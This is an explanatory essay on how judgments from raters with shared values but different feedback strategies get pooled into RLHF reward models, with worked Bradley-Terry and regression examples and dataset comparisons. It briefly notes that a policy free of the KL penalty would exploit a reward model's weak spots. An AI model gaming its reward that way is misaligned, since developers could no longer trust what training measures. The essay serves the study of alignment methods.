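# When raters with the same values judge differently: feedback strategies pooled into one reward model

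## How many people's judgments become one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. Developers use it because good behaviour in open-ended conversation is hard to write down as a rule, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. The people who make these judgments are called raters, though a rater can also be another language model. Developers first fit a reward model to the judgments, which gives any output a numerical score, and then train the language model to write outputs that score well.

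Many raters usually provide judgments for one reward model. Pooling means training the model on all of their judgments without giving it information about who made each one.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked four to nine outputs, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the team trained the reward model on those pairs. In the last step, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to earn higher scores. Raters take no part in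 this step, so their judgments affect the policy only as the reward model has learned them, correctly or not.

The policy also pays a price for drifting from its starting point. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $r$ the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this step, KL a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and $\tau$ the price of drift. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the reason for the penalty: a reward model is never perfect, and a policy free to wander would exploit its weak spots.

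The exact solution multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\tau = 0.1$, the higher-reward answer ends up with 73% of their combined probability, and with $\tau = 0.02$ it gets 99%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that mistakes in combining people's judgments can look minor in the reward model but grow large in the policy.

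### Two ways to fit the reward

Most RLHF data consists of pairwise comparisons, judgments of which of two outputs is better. To turn them into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It makes the chance of preferring output A to output B a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

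Suppose the reward model currently gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 0.73. The loss for one judgment is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the rewards to make the total loss small. If 73 of 100 judgments of this pair favour A, the total loss is lowest at a gap of ln(73/27), or 0.99, so the current rewards are about right.

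Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit just as well, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by shifting all rewards to make the contractors' own example answers average zero.

Raters can instead give absolute scores, rating one output at a time on a fixed scale, and the reward model is trained to predict those scores. The loss is the squared error, $(r - s)^2$, where $r$ is the model's prediction and $s$ is the score. Suppose three raters give the same output a 4, a 3 and a 2. A prediction of 2.5 gives a total loss of 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.75. A prediction of 3 gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is the lowest possible total because the mean of the scores always minimizes squared error.

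Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared regression and Bradley-Terry reward models fairly for the first time, by collecting both scores and preferences on the same outputs. They tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two outputs. A regression model trained on helpfulness scores from 0 to 4 reached 93.0%, a plain Bradley-Terry model 91.5%, and a Bradley-Terry model that gave strong preferences more weight 92.7%. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on many base models and found that regression did much better, though the two sets of training data do not match quite exactly because the comparison data leaves out pairs that raters could not tell apart. Both losses remain in use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained Bradley-Terry models alongside a newer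 kind that writes a critique of the output before scoring it.

### Where the rater drops out

Over a whole dataset the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\right)$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the output that the rater preferred, $y_i^{-}$ the one that lost, and $\theta$ the reward model's parameters. The index $i$ counts judgments. No index counts people. Shuffle the column of rater names, or delete it, and the fitted reward model stays exactly the same. The regression loss is no different in this respect. Nor is Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the reward model and applies the same logistic loss to the policy itself.

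The earlier split of 73 judgments for A and 27 for B could come from 100 people who all find the choice fairly close and lean towards A, or from 73 people who would always pick A and 27 who would always pick B. The loss and the reward are the same in both cases.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out one standard set of assumptions about raters under which the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Every output has a fixed true utility. Each rater sees that utility plus a personal bias, and picks the output that then looks better. The difference between a rater's biases towards the two outputs is drawn independently from a logistic distribution for every comparison. These assumptions leave out feedback strategies, which are raters' habitual ways of turning an opinion of an output into a recorded judgment. For example, a rater whose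 bias has favoured the longer answer in a hundred comparisons in a row is no more likely than any other rater to be biased towards it in the next one.

Summing over judgments also weights people by how many judgments they produce. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that at one stage of Anthropic's data collection, roughly 20 crowd workers produced about 80% of the data. Any habits those workers had in judging would therefore have had a large influence on the reward model. The interface let workers say how strong each preference was, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

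Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that many open preference datasets don't include rater identities. HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker Nvidia, is one example. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), its first release had only mean scores, and the individual judgments came later. These judgments also lacked identities, so Huang and colleagues had to use the index number of each judgment as a stand-in for a person. The stand-ins still differed systematically. Some had higher average scores with less spread, and others showed larger gaps between the two outputs of a pair.

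Two well-known datasets do record which rater gave each judgment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, which was built from conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models and links every rating to a profile of the rater through a pseudonymous ID. MultiPref has IDs for 227 raters and four judgments of every pair, two from crowd workers and two from people whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as holding a graduate degree in the relevant field. Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is a newer and larger dataset of this kind.

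To compare raters, we need their ratings of the same items as well as their identities. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) could not use PRISM to measure how far groups of raters differ on the same items, because each PRISM conversation has only one rater. A PRISM participant who gives lower scores than another may be stricter or may have received worse answers.

| Dataset | Form of judgment | Raters | Identities released | Raters per item | Described by |
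|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Slider, recorded as 1–100 | 1,500 | Yes | One | Kirk and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Comparison, five-point | 227 | Yes | Four | Jha; Huang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | Best of four | 3,603 | Yes | Ten or more on 2,582 prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | Scores 0–4, and comparisons | Not stated | No | Three to five for most comparisons | Wang and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
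| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Comparison | 115 | No | One | Zhang and colleagues |

### How often raters disagree

The early RLHF papers reported agreement between raters largely in passing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reported 72% agreement on the comparisons that trained its reward model, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement, and 77.3% among a second group of contractors who had taken no screening test. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, which they called poor.

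Raters do not appear to agree more in recent data. Jha found in August 2026 that the two experts who judged the same MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, though this figure counts ties as a label and so isn't directly comparable with the older ones. A cleaner figure comes from the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners. Careless mistakes are an unlikely explanation, since two people rarely make the same one, but toss-ups could produce this pattern without any real difference between the groups. If all four people choose an output at random and each group happens to be unanimous, the groups will pick opposite winners half the time.

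Some of the disagreement is within individual raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Some of those gaps may be justified by differences between the prompts, but probably not all of them.

Some disagreement also seems to go away when raters discuss the comparisons. In the 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Where they had discussed the comparisons, agreement was about 95%. Discussion can catch mistakes and put pressure on the person in the minority. It can also settle what raters are supposed to look for, and disagreement about that is neither a mistake nor a difference in values.

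A dataset can also reach high agreement because its creators discard disagreement. The raw comparisons that Wang and colleagues collected had a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.489. The team kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and threw out the pairs where even those three lay far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. This filtering removes outlying judgments whether they come from a rater's unusual habits, unusual values or inattention.

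An early experiment by Ouyang and colleagues suggests that pooling does little damage. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. So most of what a reward model learns from some raters carries over to others. But a habit common to all the groups would carry over as well as a common value, and these contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

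### If everyone wanted the same thing

Writers in this field tend to explain disagreement between raters in one of two ways. Standard practice, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats conflicting judgments as noisy readings of one common truth. Critics of that practice reply that people hold different values and that a single reward model hides the conflict. Both explanations are surely right some of the time, but neither covers raters who want the same thing from an AI system and still judge differently.

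To study that case by itself, assume the raters share a utility, meaning they would all endorse the same ranking of outputs and the same strengths of preference. Pooling their judgments would then be more or less harmless if they differed only by independent slips, because such slips even out as judgments accumulate, but habits of judging need not even out.

Strict raters give lower scores than lenient raters to outputs of the same quality. Some raters mark an output down for each error they find, while others look for strengths and forgive its weaknesses. Raters also differ in whether they judge an output against their own standard or against the alternative on the screen.

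The form of the question can bring out that last difference even within one group of people. The HelpSteer2 raters scored two outputs separately and then compared them. Wang and colleagues found that the raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the cases where both outputs had received the same helpfulness score.

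## What separates a feedback strategy from a value, a mistake and noise

Let $u$ be the utility that all raters share. What rater $j$ actually records is a judgment

$$s_j = g_j(u, c) + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is the context, meaning everything else that can affect the judgment: the features of the output, the alternative on the screen, the wording of the question, the guidelines. The function $g_j$ is the rater's feedback strategy. The term $\varepsilon$ is noise, the part that would come out differently if the same person judged the same output again in the same context. Noise averages to zero over many repeats, because anything that did not average out would belong to $g_j$. In a pairwise comparison, $g_j$ gives the probability of picking each output, and the noise lies in which one the rater happens to pick.

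Raters differ in values when they have different $u$, and in strategy when they have different $g_j$. A mistake is a judgment that the rater would withdraw on reflection. It can come from noise, as a misclick does, or from the strategy itself. For example, a rater who learns that they have been unintentionally marking down every answer with bullet points might withdraw all of those judgments. But a strict rater who learns that other people give higher scores may not want to withdraw any.

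Noise is the easiest of these to measure, because you only have to ask the same rater twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of outputs on a five-point scale and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Scores from different raters correlated at 0.69 on questions about form but only 0.45 on questions about meaning. Much of the disagreement about meaning was therefore probably stable, though a stable difference can come from either a strategy or a value.

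### Six forms of strategy

We can sort strategies by what $g_j$ does to $u$. One of the forms is easier to describe if we write the shared utility as a weighted sum, $u = \sum_k w_k q_k$, where $q_k$ is the output's quality on aspect $k$, such as accuracy or clarity, and $w_k$ is the weight that everyone would endorse.

| Form | What the rater records | Example | Order given by $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
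| Shifting the scale | $u - b_j$ | A strict rater scores everything a point lower | Preserved |
| Stretching the scale | $m + a_j(u - m)$, with $m$ the midpoint and $a_j > 0$ | A rater with high centrality stays near the middle ($a_j < 1$) | Preserved |
| Moving a threshold | "Acceptable" if $u > t_j$ | One rater accepts answers worth 4, another only those worth 6 | Never reversed, but many outputs tie |
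| Reweighting aspects | $\sum_k v_{jk} q_k$ | A rater counts errors and little else | Can be reversed |
| Changing the point of comparison | $u - r_j(c)$, with $r_j$ the reference point | A rater scores each answer against the one beside it | Preserved on one screen, can be reversed across screens |
| Staying silent | $u$, or nothing | A rater skips pairs that look close | Preserved where there is a judgment |

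The harm from reweighting is the easiest to see. Suppose accuracy and clarity deserve equal weight. Answer A scores 5 on both, so it is worth 5. Answer B scores 6 on accuracy and 2 on clarity, so it is worth 4. A rater who gives accuracy 90% of the weight scores A at 5 and B at 5.6, and so picks B, the worse answer, every time.

A moving reference point can do the same across screens. An answer worth 4 looks good beside one worth 2 (a difference of +2), and an answer worth 5 looks poor beside one worth 6 (−1). If the rater turns those impressions into scores, the answer worth 4 gets a higher score than the answer worth 5.

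The last column describes one rater at a time and ignores rounding and the ends of the scale, which can turn small differences into ties. Across raters, even a harmless-looking shift can reverse the order. If a strict rater takes two points off an answer worth 6 and an accurate rater gives 5 to an answer worth 5, the better answer is recorded as 4 and the worse one as 5. When comparisons are pooled, the rater's strategy becomes hidden context, and the reward model may learn something closer to a Borda count (the average probability that an output is preferred to the others) than to $u$.

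### Three hard cases

A rater might penalise every factual error, however small. If one answer explains an illness clearly but gets the year of its discovery wrong, this rater places it below a vaguer answer without errors. This is a strategy if the rater agrees that a patient would be better off with the clear answer, but marks it down because checking facts is how they do the job. It is a value if they would still want the model to give the vaguer answer after thinking about the patient. The recorded judgments are the same in both cases, so the ratings alone are not enough to tell a strategy from a value. The definition also doesn't clearly classify a rater who starts with a habit and comes to believe in it over a few thousand judgments.

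A rater who follows the guidelines to the letter is a different problem, because their judgments may depend very little on what they think of the output. Whether this distorts the data depends on what the developers asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a descriptive approach, which surveys what raters believe, from a prescriptive one, which has raters apply a single belief written into the guidelines. Literal raters are ideal for the prescriptive approach but of little use for a survey of beliefs. Pay can push people towards this strategy. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers and concludes that data workers in insecure jobs often put complying with the requester ahead of their honest opinion, to avoid losing money. Datasets normally don't preserve which rule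 a rater had in mind, but raters could be asked to record it with each judgment, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes.

A rater with no opinion does not fit the formula, because there is no $u$ for $g_j$ to act on. Survey researchers call such a rater's answers "non-attitudes". If the rater has to move a slider, the resulting score looks like any other. If the position is random, it can be treated as noise. But raters without an opinion may also have habits, such as choosing the middle of the scale or the answer on the left, and those habits would not average out.

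### Tests and where they fail

The definition of a mistake suggests testing for one directly, by showing people their judgments again and seeing which ones they withdraw. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) did this for choices between lotteries. Participants first said, with money at stake, whether they wanted certain rules to choose for them. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. About 85% wanted the rules. Participants then made their own choices, which often broke the rules, and the experimenters showed them the conflict. In 47% of cases participants changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule. In just over a third they changed neither, which makes it hard to say what they endorsed.

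A rule-by-rule reanalysis of the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) weakens this result. People were more willing to revise choices that broke a rule than choices that broke a deliberately absurd control rule, but this held for only two of the six rules. An experiment with 451 new participants confirmed the effect for one of those two. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people cannot see the conflict when the rule is complicated. If so, a rater who stands by a judgment may not have understood what is wrong with it. A rater who revises a judgment, on the other hand, may simply have been persuaded to, since these experiments all involve some "education" or "preaching", as *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out.

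Reflection has also been useful with raters of text. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences for whether one follows from the other, and explained each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. They stood by 89% of their own, but on 188 of the 500 items at least one person rejected an explanation they had written. Removing these self-rejected explanations raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the items still had 1.5 different labels on average. So mistakes were common, but they accounted for only part of the disagreement. Raters may also have rejected some of their own explanations out of deference, because they saw everyone's before deciding about their own.

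Reflection does not separate strategies from values, because people may endorse both. One could separate them by having raters judge the same outputs again under a common instruction, for example to pick the answer they would rather have received and to ignore errors that make no difference to its use. Disagreement that disappears would count as strategy, and the rest as value.

This test can fail in both directions. A firm enough instruction produces agreement among raters with different values, which is the aim of the prescriptive approach. Raters may also read the instruction differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they will still disagree under the common instruction, although they may want the same thing from the model. I would trust the test most when the instruction changes only how raters use the scale or what they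 compare against, and does not define what makes an output good.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed sorting of real disagreements, based on the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which output was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. The researchers developed a set of categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then applied it to 50 new pairs from each, with moderate agreement (a kappa of just under 0.6). A disagreement can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

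| Class | Category | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Mostly creative writing | 14% | 22% |
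| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to hold back because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to say that the task can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other failures | Whether an error is there and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

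Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than raters' errors. That seems right, but a predilection can be a value or a strategy. Someone may pick the shorter answer because they like short answers, or because they have two hundred pairs to get through and stopped reading the longer one. The categories record how the outputs differ but not why a rater cared. In the errors category, one rater may have missed the error, another may have gone looking for it, and a third may have seen it but thought it unimportant.

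How preferences are calculated from scores also affects which strategies show up. HelpSteer2 derived each preference from the difference between one rater's two scores. This cancels out a strict rater's severity, but a rater's tendency to stay in the middle of the scale can still turn a strong preference into a slight one.

Zhang and colleagues then found that reward models mostly treat contested pairs like pairs with an agreed winner. A regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores rated the two outputs 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. The average gap was 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

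They also tested whether a small gap in reward could be used to identify contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

Part of the reason is that developers often train on the majority's choice, which treats a 3–1 split the same as a 4–0 one. Training on every individual judgment should in principle shrink the gap on contested pairs, but it did not help, probably because the test pairs were new to the model. It had to predict from the text alone how raters would split, and if raters prefer a feature such as length on most pairs, the model will give that feature a higher reward on the contested ones too.

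Models that predict a spread of rewards for each output did better. One that predicts a mean and a variance reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, without losing accuracy in predicting which output raters prefer. A large variance still does not show whether raters want different things or judge differently.

### Unstable answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the possibility that many judgments express no preference. They place judgments on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, to genuine preferences. Constructed preferences fall in between and carry some information. The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form a different one tomorrow. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers failures of the task itself, such as a rater not reading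 the output.

Their diagnostics all test whether a rater answers consistently at different times, under different wordings, in different orders, and on different items that involve the same value. They write a response as $r_a(x, c)$, for rater $a$, item $x$ and condition $c$, and the idea is to hold $x$ fixed, vary $c$ and see whether the response changes. As they acknowledge, this cannot detect a rater who consistently interprets the question in an unusual way, and most feedback strategies are of that kind.

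Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person had scored the same reply by the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same simple greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They argue that no plausible preference could explain this. A feedback strategy could, because PRISM conversations open with replies from several models side by side, and the cases were not matched on those other replies. A rater who scores each reply relative to the others might give the same greeting 100 beside three poor replies and 10 beside three better ones.

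Ghafouri and colleagues take their evidence on wording from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. On pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between these two versions, so raters as a group saw a difference that the researchers did not. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* makes the more general point that people who break a norm of consistency in an experiment don't necessarily decide badly in real life.

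### Noise filter or strictness filter?

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

The 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6 to 7 points. The flip counts come from repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150.

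A bigger problem is that Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across different prompts, and nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They read a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a low ratio as a sign of stable ones.

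But Li and colleagues had written prompts at eleven levels of harm, from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose two themes each have three prompts, which deserve scores of 10, 50 and 90. A rater who gives exactly those scores in both themes has a ratio above 1, and so counts as inconsistent. Another rater, who reacts mainly to the topic, gives 80, 90 and 100 in one theme and 0, 10 and 20 in the other, for a ratio of about 0.05. The filter would drop the first rater, who made no errors, and keep the second.

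This would also help to explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings (the correlation between the ratio and the mean rating was −0.65). If people rate anything on an alarming topic as very harmful, their scores will bunch near the top of the scale. The filter probably removes some careless raters too, though we can't tell from the data how many. But it seems to select at least partly for strictness, and there is no good reason to treat what it removes as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

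### When to correct a strategy

Even a clearly identified strategy may not need correcting. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have. As an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. As evidence, they help the designers learn facts or what a community thinks. As an authority, they have the standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

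If raters serve as an extension of the designers' judgment, the designers can correct any departure from that judgment without knowing whether it comes from a strategy or a value. OpenAI's InstructGPT team largely worked this way. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when hiring raters.

When raters are evidence about facts, correcting for a strategy is like correcting a thermometer that reads two degrees low. In Coyne's example, where the question is whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine, raters who hunt for errors are useful, and designers should correct for the strategy of raters who forgive errors. The distinction between strategies and values matters most when raters are evidence about a community's views, such as what it finds offensive. Designers should then remove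 the effects of $g_j$ and leave $u$ alone, since changing $u$ would misrepresent those views.

Correcting raters' judgments is harder to justify when the raters have authority over the question. Coyne would give representative raters a real say in whether a model should take sides in a political controversy, and designers who adjust those raters' judgments are overruling them. But leaving the scores alone also favors some raters, because one who uses the whole scale has more influence on an average than one who stays near the middle. Putting everyone on the same scale is then a matter of fairness, a bit like giving each person one vote. Changing the weight that raters give to accuracy or kindness would be much harder to defend, unless the raters took their judgments back.

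Raters often have to guess which role they have. Coyne points out that OpenAI's instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or one's own view. Two raters with the same values can choose differently, and that choice becomes part of each rater's feedback strategy.

Whether the PluriHarms filter is appropriate also depends on the raters' role. A company that wants a cautious model and treats raters as an extension of itself could reasonably keep the stricter half. If the aim is to learn what the public considers harmful, the same filter would raise the estimate by 6 or 7 points.

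## What pooling does when raters share the same values

Suppose all raters endorse the same utility $u$ and disagree only because they judge differently. Whether a reward model trained on their pooled judgments recovers $u$ depends on how the raters' strategies transform $u$, and sometimes on which raters judge which outputs.

### Raters who are more or less consistent

Some raters pick the better output more reliably than others. We can model this by giving each rater $j$ a rationality parameter $\beta_j$, so that they pick A over B with probability $\sigma(\beta_j \Delta)$, where $\Delta = u_A - u_B$ is the true gap. Halving $\beta_j$ has the same effect on a rater's choices as halving $\Delta$. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), it lowers the share of correct choices on a pair from 90% to 75%.

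Pooling averages the raters' logistic curves:

$$\bar{P}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(\beta_j \Delta)$$

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters does not generally follow a Bradley-Terry model. The reward model still fits a single logistic curve. If raters have compared only two outputs for a prompt, it sets the difference between their rewards to $\ln(\bar{P}/(1-\bar{P}))$.

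Suppose half the raters have a rationality of 0.5 and the other half have 3. The table shows how often each half picks the better output and the gap the reward model fits.

| True gap | Rationality 0.5 | Rationality 3 | Pooled | Fitted gap | Fitted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 57% | 54% | 0.17 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 82% | 69% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 62% | 95% | 79% | 1.31 | 1.31 |
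| 2 | 73% | 99.8% | 86% | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 88% | over 99.9% | 94% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The overall scale of the rewards is arbitrary, so turning a gap of 1 into 1.31 wouldn't matter if a gap of 2 became 2.62, but it becomes 1.85. When the gap is small, both halves of the pool respond to it, and the fitted gap is roughly the true gap times the average rationality of 1.75. When the gap is large, the consistent raters are already almost unanimous, so only the inconsistent ones respond to a further increase, and each extra point of true gap adds only about 0.5 to the fitted gap.

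Pooling preserves the order of the outputs. Every curve in the average rises with $\Delta$, so the average does too, and if developers sample pairs uniformly, a better output wins more of its comparisons and gets a higher reward. This assumes that no rater has negative rationality, which would mean tending to pick the worse output. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, allow for such raters when they estimate rationality from background information.

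The reward model can rank outputs wrongly when pairs are not sampled uniformly. Let four outputs A, B, C and D be worth 2.2, 2, 0 and 1, and suppose the same mixed pool contains only comparisons of A with C, B with D, and D with C. The reward model places A 1.94 above C. It places B 1.31 above D and D 1.31 above C, so B is 2.62 above C. B therefore gets a higher reward than A, although every rater thinks A is better. Raters never directly compare most of the outputs that a reward model has to score, so the model depends on indirect links like these, although it makes them through similarities in the text rather than chains of comparisons.

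A theoretical result also supports this. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove that the best achievable average utility can be arbitrarily many times higher than the average utility RLHF achieves if the two outputs in a comparison pair are not sampled independently. Their raters may have different utilities, so the result covers much worse conflicts than the one in my example.

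### What distorted gaps do to the policy

If pooling shrank every reward gap by the same factor, developers could compensate by lowering $\tau$, the weight on the drift penalty, because the optimal policy depends only on $r/\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ cannot correct uneven shrinkage.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, the true gap is 2 and $\tau$ is 0.5. With the fitted gap of 1.85, the worse answer keeps 2.4% of their combined probability. If the fitted gap were in proportion to the 1.31 on easier cases, it would be 2.62, and the worse answer would keep 0.5%. The policy therefore gives the worse answer more than four times as often as it should, given how firmly it avoids small flaws.

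Compressed gaps can also slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the outputs the policy is likely to write. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Halving every gap divides the variance by four, which raises this lower bound by about 60%. The result holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. In their experiments, a proxy reward with higher variance sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

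Developers often normalize rewards to a common scale, which corrects uniform shrinkage but does not change the ratios between gaps. A benchmark like RewardBench would not reveal the problem, because it does not measure the size of the gaps.

### Absolute scores with an offset

In another example, raters give absolute scores to two outputs worth 6 and 5. Lenient raters add 2 points to every score, and strict raters subtract 2.

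If the pool is evenly split and developers assign raters at random, the offsets only add variance. With one rating per output, from different raters, the worse output scores higher a quarter of the time, when a strict rater gives the better output a 4 and a lenient rater gives the other a 7. With 100 ratings of each output, the standard error of the difference is 0.28, so a true difference of 1 is easy to detect.

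Things go wrong when assignment is uneven. If strict raters provide 70% of the better output's ratings and 30% of the other's, the averages are

$$6 - 0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 2 = 5.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 - 0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 2 = 5.8$$

and the order reverses. It does so whenever the share of strict raters differs between the two outputs by more than 25 percentage points. More ratings don't help, because they only bring the averages closer to 5.2 and 5.8.

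Such imbalances can easily arise by accident. A developer might hire a second, stricter team just as a new version of the language model comes out, so that most of the new version's answers go to strict raters. Because the reward model's only input is text, it will learn to associate the low scores with whatever sets the new answers apart, perhaps more headings, and then mark down headings everywhere.

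If a rater is strict or lenient by a fixed amount, that amount cancels when the same rater judges both outputs. A strict rater might give 4 and 3 where a lenient rater gives 8 and 7, but both put the better output one point ahead. Severity therefore doesn't affect pairwise comparisons. It also doesn't affect the difference between two scores from the same rater, except near the ends of the scale. On a scale that stops at 7, for example, the lenient rater would have to give both outputs a 7. When raters score outputs separately, developers can estimate each rater's severity and subtract it, but they need to know who gave which score.

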